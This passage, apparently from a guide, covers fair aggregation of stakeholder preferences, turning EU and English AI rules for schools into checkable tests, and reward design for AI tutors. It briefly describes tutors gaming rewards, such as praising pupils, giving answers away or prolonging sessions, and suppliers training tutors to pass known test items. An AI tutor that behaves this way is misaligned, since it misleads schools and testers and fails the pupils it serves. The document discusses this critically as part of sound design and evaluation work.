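| Sum of the groups' utilities | 19 | 18 | 11 | P |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 0 | 6 | 0 | Q |
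| Product of the utilities | 0 | 216 | 0 | Q |
| Sum, with the teachers' scale halved | 14.5 | 15 | 10.5 | Q |
| Sum over 600 parents, 50 teachers and 1,000 students | 6,450 | 9,900 | 10,050 | R |

Ranking plans by the sum selects P because parents and teachers together gain a little more from P than students lose by not getting Q. The worst-off rule compares plans only by the score of the group that does worst under each. This protects the students here, but it can be extreme, since a plan that gives every group 3 would rank above one that gives two groups 10 and the third 2.9. The product is zero if any group gets nothing, so ranking by it favours balanced plans while still giving some credit for large gains.

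Halving the teachers' scale turns their utilities into 4.5, 3 and 0.5. The sum now selects Q, even though the teachers still rank the plans in the same order and the gap between P and Q is still three-fifths of the gap between Q and R.

The halved numbers are just as valid as the originals, because a utility scale has no natural unit. Teachers' and parents' choices can show how the plans compare for each group, but not whether a teacher's 9 represents as much benefit as a parent's 9. To add the two, somebody has to decide what counts as equal benefit for different people.

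One option is to rescale everyone's answers so that their worst plan is 0 and their best is 1. This gives a teacher for whom the plans differ by five minutes about as much say as a student who would lose an hour's sleep. Another is to ask what each person would pay for their preferred plan, but this favours rich families, who can pay more for something that matters less to them. A third is to compare something concrete, such as hours of sleep lost, which is easier to check. Data on sleep, travel and pay can inform the comparison, but someone still has to decide that sleep is what should count.

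The product avoids the problem of units, since halving one group's scale halves the product for every plan. But it depends on where each scale starts. If the designer adds 10 to all the students' utilities, the products become 900 for P, 576 for Q and 0 for R, so P ranks first. Adding 10 doesn't affect which plan has the highest sum. A designer who uses the product therefore has to define zero carefully, for example as the outcome if the groups can't agree.

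She also has to decide whether to count groups or people. Counting people selects R here because there are so many students. Counting groups gives each of the 50 teachers 20 times as much influence as a student. A group's average may also hide disagreement, since a 6 can come from students who all feel lukewarm or from some who love the plan and some who hate it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

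The economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous result in 1950 that people sometimes take to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem is narrower. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of at least three options and produce one consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
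- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on their views of a third option.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose parents rank three plans P, Q, R, teachers rank them Q, R, P and students rank them R, P, Q. Two of the three groups prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

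In the district's example, parents and teachers both rank the plans P, Q, R, and students rank them R, Q, P. Majority voting gives a clear order of P, Q, R. By the theorem, a voting rule must fail for some set of rankings, but majority voting doesn't fail for this one. That doesn't make the result fair to students, because rankings can't show that P is worth nothing to them.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the sum, the worst-off rule or the product, since all three use more information than rankings. They avoid its result only if utilities are comparable between people in some way. The sum compares people's gains and losses, the worst-off rule compares how well off they are, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each person. The theorem doesn't determine which rule the district should use, but it shows that a district unwilling to make any comparison between people will have to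 give up one of the other conditions.

A related result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, shows that any non-dictatorial voting rule under which at least three options can win will sometimes reward a voter for lying about her ranking. Summing reported utilities has the same weakness. If the students report that Q is worth 8 to them when it is really worth 6, Q's total rises to 20 and it beats P, which leaves the students better off. Deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof for pupils because it assumes that each family cares only about its own child's school. That assumption doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same timetable.

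### Letting models of the stakeholders vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built a computer model of each stakeholder and had the models vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. The charity had to balance need against driving distance, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. A school deciding which pupil gets the next free hour of tutoring faces a similar problem.

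Twenty-three people took part, including the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and staff of the recipient organisations. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. A program used the answers to estimate a weight for each factor, much as in a choice experiment. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models. They then saw example decisions from the estimated model and from their own rules, and picked the model that represented them better.

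For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Staff see a list of recommendations with explanations, such as the average rank from each stakeholder group, and make the final decision.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to organisations with greater need than human dispatchers did, without making deliveries less efficient. The test doesn't show that voting caused the improvement, because a single designer using the same eight factors might have written a formula that also did better than busy dispatchers.

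The Borda rule uses only rankings, so it avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, but it fails Arrow's second condition. Suppose five models vote on which pupil gets an hour of tutoring. Three rank Maya above Omar and two rank Omar above Maya, so Maya wins by three points to two. Then Zoe joins the waiting list. The first three models rank the pupils Maya, Omar, Zoe, and the other two rank them Omar, Zoe, Maya. Omar now has seven points, Maya six and Zoe two. A school would find it hard to explain to Maya's parents that she lost the hour because Zoe joined, although no model changed how it ranked Maya against Omar.

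Like pairwise comparisons, the rankings don't show how strong a preference is, so a teacher who thinks one pupil urgently needs help can't convey that urgency in the vote.

The process also takes a lot of time. Over a year, Lee and colleagues held four or five sessions with each participant who completed the study, and only 15 of the 23 did. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the service works and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Nearly all the participants were white. A school that used the method for tutoring could leave out pupils in the same way, and the other models' votes would not correct for it.

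### A reward function for each stakeholder

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes giving each stakeholder a reward function, a formula that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A learned model predicts how likely each outcome is under each action, and the system calculates each stakeholder's expected reward from these probabilities.

Suppose a university is deciding whether an adviser should phone a first-year student. The model gives her an 80% chance of staying if he phones and 70% if he doesn't. She scores the four possible results as follows:

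| | She stays | She leaves | Her expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He phones | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 |
| He doesn't phone | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |

She would slightly prefer the call. The system repeats this calculation for the adviser and the university, then combines the results with a rule such as the sum, the worst-off rule or the product. This design would have avoided one of Wisconsin's problems, because it separates the prediction from the value of acting on it. But it requires a good estimate of what the call achieves.

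Vineis and colleagues' system chooses an aggregation rule by trying several on past data, rating the results on measures such as accuracy and fairness, and selecting the rule with the best weighted total. This leaves the hardest decision with whoever chooses the measures and weights. A university could consult students carefully about their reward functions and then overrule them by giving accuracy a weight of 0.9. The system also rescales each measure so that the best rule in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Adding a poor rule can therefore change which of the others wins, just as a bad draft changed the choice between timetables A and B.

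The tests used data on loans and on home visits to infants. For the loans, the stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator. Systems that served only one stakeholder, or that optimised only predictions, tended to do well on accuracy and worse on fairness. More accurate predictions did not improve the other measures as much. No real bank, applicant or regulator took part. Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves and added random noise. They gave the regulator a preference for fair access to credit, so it isn't surprising that rules which counted the regulator produced fairer results. The tests show that the calculations work, but not whether real people could supply the scores.

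Scaling every reward from 0 to 1 is a substantive choice, as the teachers' halved scale shows, though the proposal presents it as a technical step that makes stakeholders comparable. It gives the same range to a student whose place at university is at stake and an adviser who would rather not make a call.

The basic version assumes that stakeholders report honestly. An extension gives a formula for how much worse the result could get if a group distorts its rewards by a limited amount. Vineis and colleagues do not specify the formula's constants, which depend on the aggregation rule, so a university could not yet use the formula to calculate a guarantee.

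### Asking people about the objective itself

Under the two previous proposals, people judge particular decisions or outcomes. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes also asking people what the system should aim for. A parent may care about how the district treats other children as well as her own. Parents in San Francisco and Oakland who valued diverse schools could not express this in a ranked list.

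Their main example is inequality. Each person's total value for a plan is:

own utility − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

α measures how much a person minds being worse off than others, and β how much she minds being better off. Each average covers everyone else. The average for α counts zero for anyone who is not ahead of her, and the average for β counts zero for anyone who is not behind her. The designer asks people for α and β as well as their utilities, then maximises the sum of these total values.

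Suppose two schools share a tutoring budget. Plan A gives them utilities of 10 and 4, and Plan B gives them 6.5 each. A standard optimiser would choose Plan A, because its total is 14 and Plan B's is 13. If both schools have an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, Plan A is worth 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4 to the first school and 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 to the second, a total of 12.2. Plan B has no inequality, so its total is still 13, and the designer would choose Plan B.

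Shirali and colleagues define three ways to judge such a change. The loss is the fall in the standard total, here 14 − 13 = 1. The gain is the rise in the new total, here 13 − 12.2 = 0.8. The individual trade-off is the old utility divided by the new utility for the party that gives up the largest share, here the first school, at 10 / 6.5, or about 1.5.

The loss provably grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, and it doesn't depend on how many people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. However, the loss to a single person can grow with the number of participants, so a district should check the worst individual result as well as the total. These results are mathematical, and the proposal has not been tried with families or schools.

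The method gives people a say in something that designers usually decide alone, and it needs only a few more numbers from each person. But people may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose α and β are really 0.05 for both schools. Plan A then has a total value of 13.4, and the designer chooses it. If the second school claims an α of 0.2, A's total falls to 12.5, the designer chooses B, and the second school's utility rises from 4 to 6.5. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers, and a district would need one before relying on the numbers.

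Someone also has to choose which objectives people can express a preference about. If the form asks only about inequality, a parent can't use it to ask the district to protect small schools or spend less on software. Adding up the total values requires comparing them between people, as adding up ordinary utilities does. A district could start more simply by showing families the plans that two or three objectives produce and asking which they would want if they didn't know which school their child would attend.

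## Turning regulators' requirements into conditions that can be checked

Some limits come from law. The law sometimes specifies a number that a designer can give the solver, but more often it uses a word such as "appropriate", and somebody has to decide what would satisfy it.

### From start times to human oversight

California forbids middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. Drossman and colleagues' test problem has three possible start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and both rules exclude only 7:50. If all ten schools in the problem were middle or high schools, the number of possible timetables would fall from 59,049 to 1,024. The programmer would still have to look up what counts as the start of the school day, for example whether an optional band practice at 7:15 does.

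Few requirements are this easy to check. The table starts with the easiest.

| Requirement | What a tester has to add |
|---|---|
| No high school starts before 8:30 (California) | Almost nothing |
| An AI tutor avoids statements such as "I think" (England) | A list of phrases, and a way to recognise role-play, which is exempt |
| An AI tutor has default time limits (England) | The number of minutes |
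| No AI system infers pupils' emotions (EU) | A definition of inferring an emotion |
| People oversee a high-risk system (EU) | A judgement of how much oversight is enough |

The time limit looks like California's rule but gives no number, so a supplier could comply by setting it at eight hours. Oversight is even harder to check. If teachers change only 1% of the marks that a system proposes, the system may be accurate or the teachers may have stopped checking. A tester could plant 50 wrong marks and count how many the teachers catch, but there is no formula for deciding whether catching 40 is enough.

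### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the four listed uses in education, which apply from early childhood to adult education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
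- evaluating what people have learned
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The draft limits the second use to evaluations that count towards a final result. A system that marks exams is therefore high-risk, but a tutor that adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not. The tutor becomes high-risk if it also writes a report at the end of each unit and teachers use these reports when they set final grades. So a supplier has to know how teachers use its product before it can tell which rules apply.

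The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page doesn't include dropout warnings among its examples. A system like Wisconsin's gives staff information about students' progress, so it resembles the learning analytics platforms that the draft leaves out. But if a school used the labels to decide who may take advanced courses, the third use would probably cover it.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. Systems that do narrow supporting tasks, such as sorting application files or averaging a student's marks, can be exempt. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them. The Commission counts it as profiling when school assignment software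 uses home addresses and sibling attendance.

It is less clear whether a matching rule such as deferred acceptance is an AI system. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* explains that earlier Commission guidelines exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and deferred acceptance fits that description. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that those guidelines contradict the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and lists "search and optimisation" among AI technologies. A district that relied on the exclusion would be taking a risk, because the draft guidelines name automated school assignment as high-risk. A start-time solver carries less risk, because it assigns times to schools and makes none of the decisions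 on the high-risk list.

### The ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. A system may detect a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. EPALE, an EU website for adult educators, lists emotion recognition to assess students' attention as banned. Eye-tracking to spot unauthorised material in an online exam is allowed if the system infers no emotion.

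A tester can turn this into four questions:

1. Does an educational institution use the system?
2. Does the system use biometric data?
3. Does it infer an emotion?
4. Is its purpose something other than medicine or safety?

If every answer is yes, the ban applies. The third question causes the most trouble. Suppose a webcam program reports that a pupil is "bored", and after the ban its supplier changes the label to "low engagement" without changing the calculation. A tester who reads only the labels would pass it. She should also check what data the supplier trained the program on and what teachers think the label means.

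A system outside the ban may still be high-risk. Suppliers also have to reconcile the ban with rules elsewhere. Under England's standards, AI tutors should detect signs of distress, including negative emotional cues in a pupil's language. A camera that monitors pupils for boredom could not satisfy both sets of rules, but a tutor that looks for signs of distress in typed messages and alerts the school's safeguarding lead probably could, because it uses no biometric data and has a safety purpose.

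### The main duties and when they start

The Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use data of adequate quality, look for bias and keep technical documentation. The system must also be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, and the provider must keep monitoring it after the sale. Some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

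These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including all four in education. The European Union said it postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were delayed.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A state school that counts as a public authority could therefore buy a marking system in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. A private school could use an older system indefinitely without the duties applying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

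### Writing the duty to look for bias as a test

Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Suppose a company sells a machine-learning model that marks exam essays out of 100, and a tester wants to know whether it is unfair to pupils with dyslexia. She has to make at least five choices that the duty doesn't specify.

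| Choice | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Compare pupils who have a dyslexia diagnosis with all others | Pupils with undiagnosed dyslexia count as "others" |
| Treat the average mark of two experienced examiners as correct | If examiners are unfair to dyslexic pupils, a system that copies them will pass |
| Compare the average error in each group | Large errors in opposite directions cancel out |
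| Allow a shortfall of two marks | Two marks can cost a pupil a grade |
| Accept a 5% risk of passing a system that breaks the limit | Parents may want 1%, which takes more essays |

The error on an essay is the system's mark minus the examiners' mark. The shortfall is the average error for other pupils minus the average error for dyslexic pupils. If the system gives other pupils 0.5 marks too many on average and dyslexic pupils 0.7 too few, the shortfall is 1.2 marks. The system passes if the tester can be 95% confident that the shortfall is no more than two marks.

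The second choice probably matters most. A different tester might compare marks for the same essays before and after correcting the spelling, which would reveal a penalty for spelling errors even if the examiners penalise them too. But spelling may be part of what the exam is meant to assess, in which case somebody has to decide how much of the penalty is fair.

The test also needs data on who has dyslexia, and EU law gives health data special protection. The Act allows providers to use such data to look for bias if no other data would do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it. The Omnibus gave deployers a similar permission, so a school can run its own check, though the permission doesn't oblige it to.

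### Limits with a statistical guarantee

A solver can make certain that no school starts before 8:30, because it sets the start times itself. It can't make certain that a learned model will treat future pupils fairly, because the designer has only a sample of past pupils. She can limit the risk of being wrong instead:

probability that the chosen model's shortfall is above 2 marks ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is the risk she accepts, such as 0.05. The computer scientist Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019, with an experiment on predicting students' grades. In outline, it works as follows:

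1. The designer splits the data at random into two parts.
2. The software uses the first part to find the most accurate model that seems likely to meet the limit.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on that model's shortfall, at a confidence level of 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the software returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose the second part has 400 essays from each group, and errors have a standard deviation of ten marks. If the measured shortfall is 1.2, the 95% upper bound is 1.2 + 1.645 × 10 × √(2/400) ≈ 2.4, so the software returns no model. With 1,600 essays from each group and the same measured shortfall, the bound is about 1.8 and the model passes. The model may be fair enough in the first case too, but 400 essays from each group are too few to show it. Small groups are the hardest to protect this way,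 because a supplier may never find 1,600 essays by pupils with a rare disability.

The guarantee covers how often the procedure passes a model that exceeds the limit, not how many pupils get a fair mark. It also depends on testing only one model on the second part of the data. Suppose a designer tests 20 models whose true shortfalls are all just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a designer who keeps a model that passes can no longer claim a 5% risk.

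Future pupils must also resemble those in the sample. For example, the shortfall might be four marks for dyslexic pupils who type their essays and one mark for those who write by hand. If 20% type, the average is 1.6 and the model is within the limit. If 50% type the following year, the average rises to 2.5 with the same model. The designer could set a separate limit for each way of writing, but each check would then use fewer essays.

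### Two fairness conditions that conflict

A guarantee helps only after somebody has decided which condition to guarantee. Suppose a district wants a dropout warning system to be fair to pupils from two neighbourhoods, with 100 pupils each. Without help, 50 pupils from Northside and 20 from Southside would drop out. Two conditions both seem reasonable:

- **Equal error rates:** the system flags the same share of future dropouts in both neighbourhoods, and wrongly flags the same share of future graduates.
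- **Equal reliability:** a flag is equally likely to be right in both neighbourhoods.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1: equal error rates** | | |
| Future dropouts flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Future graduates flagged | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| **System 2: equal reliability** | | |
| Future dropouts flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
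| Future graduates flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

System 1 makes a flag less reliable in Southside. System 2 makes a future graduate from Northside four times as likely to get a false warning. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it could not meet both conditions unless it wrongly flagged nobody. The reason is that

odds that a flag is right = odds of dropping out × (share of dropouts flagged ÷ share of graduates flagged)

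Because the error rates are equal, the last term is 80% ÷ 10% = 8 in both neighbourhoods. The odds of dropping out are 1 to 1 in Northside and 1 to 4 in Southside, so the odds that a flag is right are 8 to 1 in Northside and 2 to 1 in Southside.

If the district required both conditions as strict limits, the software would find no useful solution, and somebody would have to choose between them based on what a flag does to a pupil. If a flag labels her in front of her teachers, a false warning does harm, and Northside's graduates have a strong complaint against System 2. If it only brings an offer of tutoring, a false warning does little harm, and the district may care more about flags being equally reliable, so that counsellors take them equally seriously in both neighbourhoods.

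### Testing one of England's standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, sets out product safety standards for AI tools in England's schools and colleges. The additions in that update include standards on pupils' cognitive development, one of which is that products should "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt".

A tester could write 200 conversations in which a pupil asks for the answer to a maths problem without trying it first. The tutor passes if it never gives a full solution. If it passes and the conversations are a random sample of such requests, the tester can be 95% confident that the tutor would give a full solution in response to fewer than about 1.5% of them.

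She first has to define a genuine attempt. If any typed answer counts, a pupil can enter "x = 2" without trying and see the solution, but if only a correct first step counts, a pupil who is completely lost will never see it. The standards help somewhat by listing pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a pupil is leaving the thinking to the software. But a pupil with a disability may dictate her answer into another program and paste it in. A reasonable definition might accept any answer that uses the numbers in the problem and gives a reason, even a wrong one, and let teachers make exceptions.

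A tutor that never shows a solution would pass all 200 conversations but could leave pupils stuck, so the test also needs a second half. The tester could add 200 conversations in which pupils make honest but mistaken attempts, and check that the tutor gives more help after each attempt. This fits another part of the standards, under which a tutor should start with hints and gradually give more detail.

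### Who settles what the rules leave open

In the EU, standards organisations will settle much of the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which these organisations write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. So if they set the acceptable shortfall for essay marking at two marks, providers will probably use two marks, whether or not anyone has asked dyslexic pupils about it.

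Outside auditors will have a smaller part because, among the listed uses, the Act involves independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems. The provider of an ordinary essay-marking system will assess its own compliance. Authorities can examine the provider's technical documentation, which must show how the system complies. A school can ask for more when it buys a system, such as the test data or permission to run its own test.

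England relies on suppliers too. The standards describe what products "should" do, although the education minister Olivia Bailey (2026) told Parliament in *Schools* that they set out safeguards developers "must meet". Nine days after the January update, Teachmate (2026) published a table explaining how its product meets each standard. Its chief executive had helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart goes further in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, claiming that the tools of her own organisation, Oak National Academy, do more than the standards ask. A school can't easily compare such claims if each supplier defines a genuine attempt in its own way. The department is working with the University of Oxford on examples of what the standards mean in practice, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites contributions.

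Critics of this kind of testing object that suppliers may aim to pass the test instead of serving the rule's purpose. A supplier that knows the 200 conversations can train its tutor to refuse those requests, while the tutor still gives answers to pupils who phrase them differently. Even an honest supplier may stop working on bias once the shortfall falls to 1.9 marks. These risks are real, but without the test schools would have only the suppliers' word that their systems meet the rule.

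Testers can make the substitution harder by writing new conversations each year, keeping them secret, and having teachers read a sample of real exchanges. They can also publish the rule's purpose alongside the test and its assumptions, so that parents can challenge details a certificate alone wouldn't show. For example, a parent who learns that "fair" allows a shortfall of up to two marks, measured against examiners who may share the bias, can challenge the two marks or the choice of examiners.

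## Choosing what a tutoring system is rewarded for

England's standards restrict when an AI tutor may show a full solution, but they don't specify which exercise or hint a pupil should get next. A tutor can learn this from a reward, but somebody has to decide what earns it. A pupil who wants to finish her homework may choose differently from a teacher who wants her to pass an exam.

### How a reward shapes a tutor

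Some tutoring systems choose each exercise based on an estimate of what the pupil knows, then record what happens and receive a reward. In Q-learning, a classic method, the software estimates how much reward each exercise will eventually lead to for a pupil at that stage. It corrects the estimate after every step and increasingly chooses the exercise with the highest estimate.

Other tutors are language models that converse with pupils. To train one with a reward, designers have it hold many conversations, score each one, and adjust the model so that replies from high-scoring conversations become more likely. They can also leave the model unchanged and instruct it, for example, to give hints instead of answers.

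Suppose a tutor can choose between three exercises, with these invented effects on one pupil:

| | Easy review | Slightly above her level | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she gets it right | 95% | 65% | 15% |
| Time she spends | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Her rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Expected gain on next month's test | 0.1 marks | 0.8 marks | 0.3 marks |

A tutoring system rewarded for high ratings or correct answers will choose an easy review, while one rewarded for time spent will choose a very hard exercise. Of these four rewards, only the student's score on a test a month later leads the system to choose the exercise that teaches the student most.

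*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes Q-learning tutors from 2003 and 2009 that received a reward only when a student had learned all the required content. Such a tutor can't earn a reward for anything else, but it gets only one reward after what may be hundreds of exercises, which gives it very little information about which of them helped.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed attempts to sequence instruction in this way in *Where's the Reward?*. According to *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they concluded that learning from rewards had worked best when psychological theory constrained it. For example, a designer could let the tutor offer only exercises whose prerequisites the pupil has mastered, so the tutor has fewer options to learn about.

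A reward can also include terms based on theories of learning. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) adds such terms to a large reward for completing a task and a small penalty for each time step. One of the theories is productive failure, the idea that students learn more if they struggle with a problem before getting help. The time penalty is the opposite of a reward for time spent, so designers can disagree even about whether a longer session is good or bad.

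### Whom each reward serves

| Reward | Whom it serves most directly | How a tutor could score well without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Student ratings | Students, as they feel after a session | Praise them and keep the work easy |
| Time spent | Suppliers, who can report high usage | Prolong the exercises |
| Correct answers in practice | Students who want to finish their homework | Give the answers away |
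| Later test scores | Students at exam time, their parents and the school | Drill the types of question on the test |
| Teachers' judgements of the teaching | Teachers | Ask thoughtful-sounding questions that don't help |

Later test scores come closest to measuring what most people want from a tutor, but they arrive weeks after the tutor's decisions and also depend on ordinary lessons. A designer may therefore need a quicker measure for training. She can choose the early measure that best predicts later scores, then check after training that it still predicts them, because the system may have learned to raise the early measure without improving later scores.

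Teachers can notice things a test misses, such as a pupil who gets the right answer but has lost confidence. However, they would have to read many conversations, and they might reward different tutors from the ones students like. In the studies that Fuligni and colleagues reviewed, 56% of students' perceptions of language-model tools were positive, while 52% of teachers' were negative.

### What students like and what teaches them

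Student ratings are quick and easy to collect, so it matters whether they track learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups for two classes late in the term. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture, while the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for the second class. Both received the same handouts and slides. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

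Among 149 students, test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but students rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student in an active class did better than about 68% of those in a lecture. A tutoring system rewarded for high ratings would have learned to choose lectures over active teaching.

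Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. The researchers think students mistook the effort these classes required for a sign of poor learning. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately. The test came straight after class, so it doesn't show who would have remembered more a month later.

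Other studies have found both patterns. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students this advanced may be better at judging their own learning. PYMNTS's *AI May Be the Classroom’s Most Unlikely Ally* mentions a Harvard and MIT trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as those in an active class and felt more engaged. Students may therefore rate better teaching higher or lower, and a designer needs a test to know which.

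### Practice scores and exam scores with GPT-4

Correct answers during practice can also be a misleading reward, although they look more objective. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, teachers reviewed a topic, then students practised with one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 or with only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without help.

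GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The average scores below, out of 100, come from the estimates in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
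| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

A designer who looked only at practice scores would have preferred GPT Base to no tutor, although GPT Base lowered exam scores. Asking students for their opinions would not have revealed the problem. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not.

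The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent this message ten times for each problem, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. But after comparing problems with high and low error rates and examining students' messages, they concluded that the lower exam scores came mainly from students relying on the tutor for answers, not from its mistakes.

GPT-4 is an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but students could be even more tempted to depend on it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT. It discusses only versions 3.5 and 4, so it is weak evidence about the models students use today.

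### Newer trials, with gains and losses

The clearest recent evidence that choosing exercises well helps students learn comes from Taiwan. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, close to 800 high school students learned Python with the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half got a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on the student's answers, edits and quality of conversation with the tutor. The the second group did better on the final exam. The researchers equated the gain to six to nine months of schooling, though the tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". No journal had yet published the paper.

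Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a British trial in which the company Eedi had human tutors check replies drafted by LearnLM, Google's language model for teaching. Pupils who received these replies solved 66.2% of new kinds of problems, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The difference is uncertain because only 165 pupils took part. The tutors approved about three in four drafts with few or no edits. Their edits record teachers' judgements, which a designer could use as a reward.

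Other results are less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with the same practice website without AI. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a university trial with 2,379 students, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. The trial had only 30 instructors, so differences between them may account for some of the gap.

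Students often ignored their AI tutors. In Tennessee, the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, cites a study in which 40–47% of students working alone never used the AI platform. A designer therefore has to consider engagement, even though time spent is a poor reward. She could set a minimum amount of use and give no reward beyond it, so that the tutor isn't rewarded for prolonging sessions.

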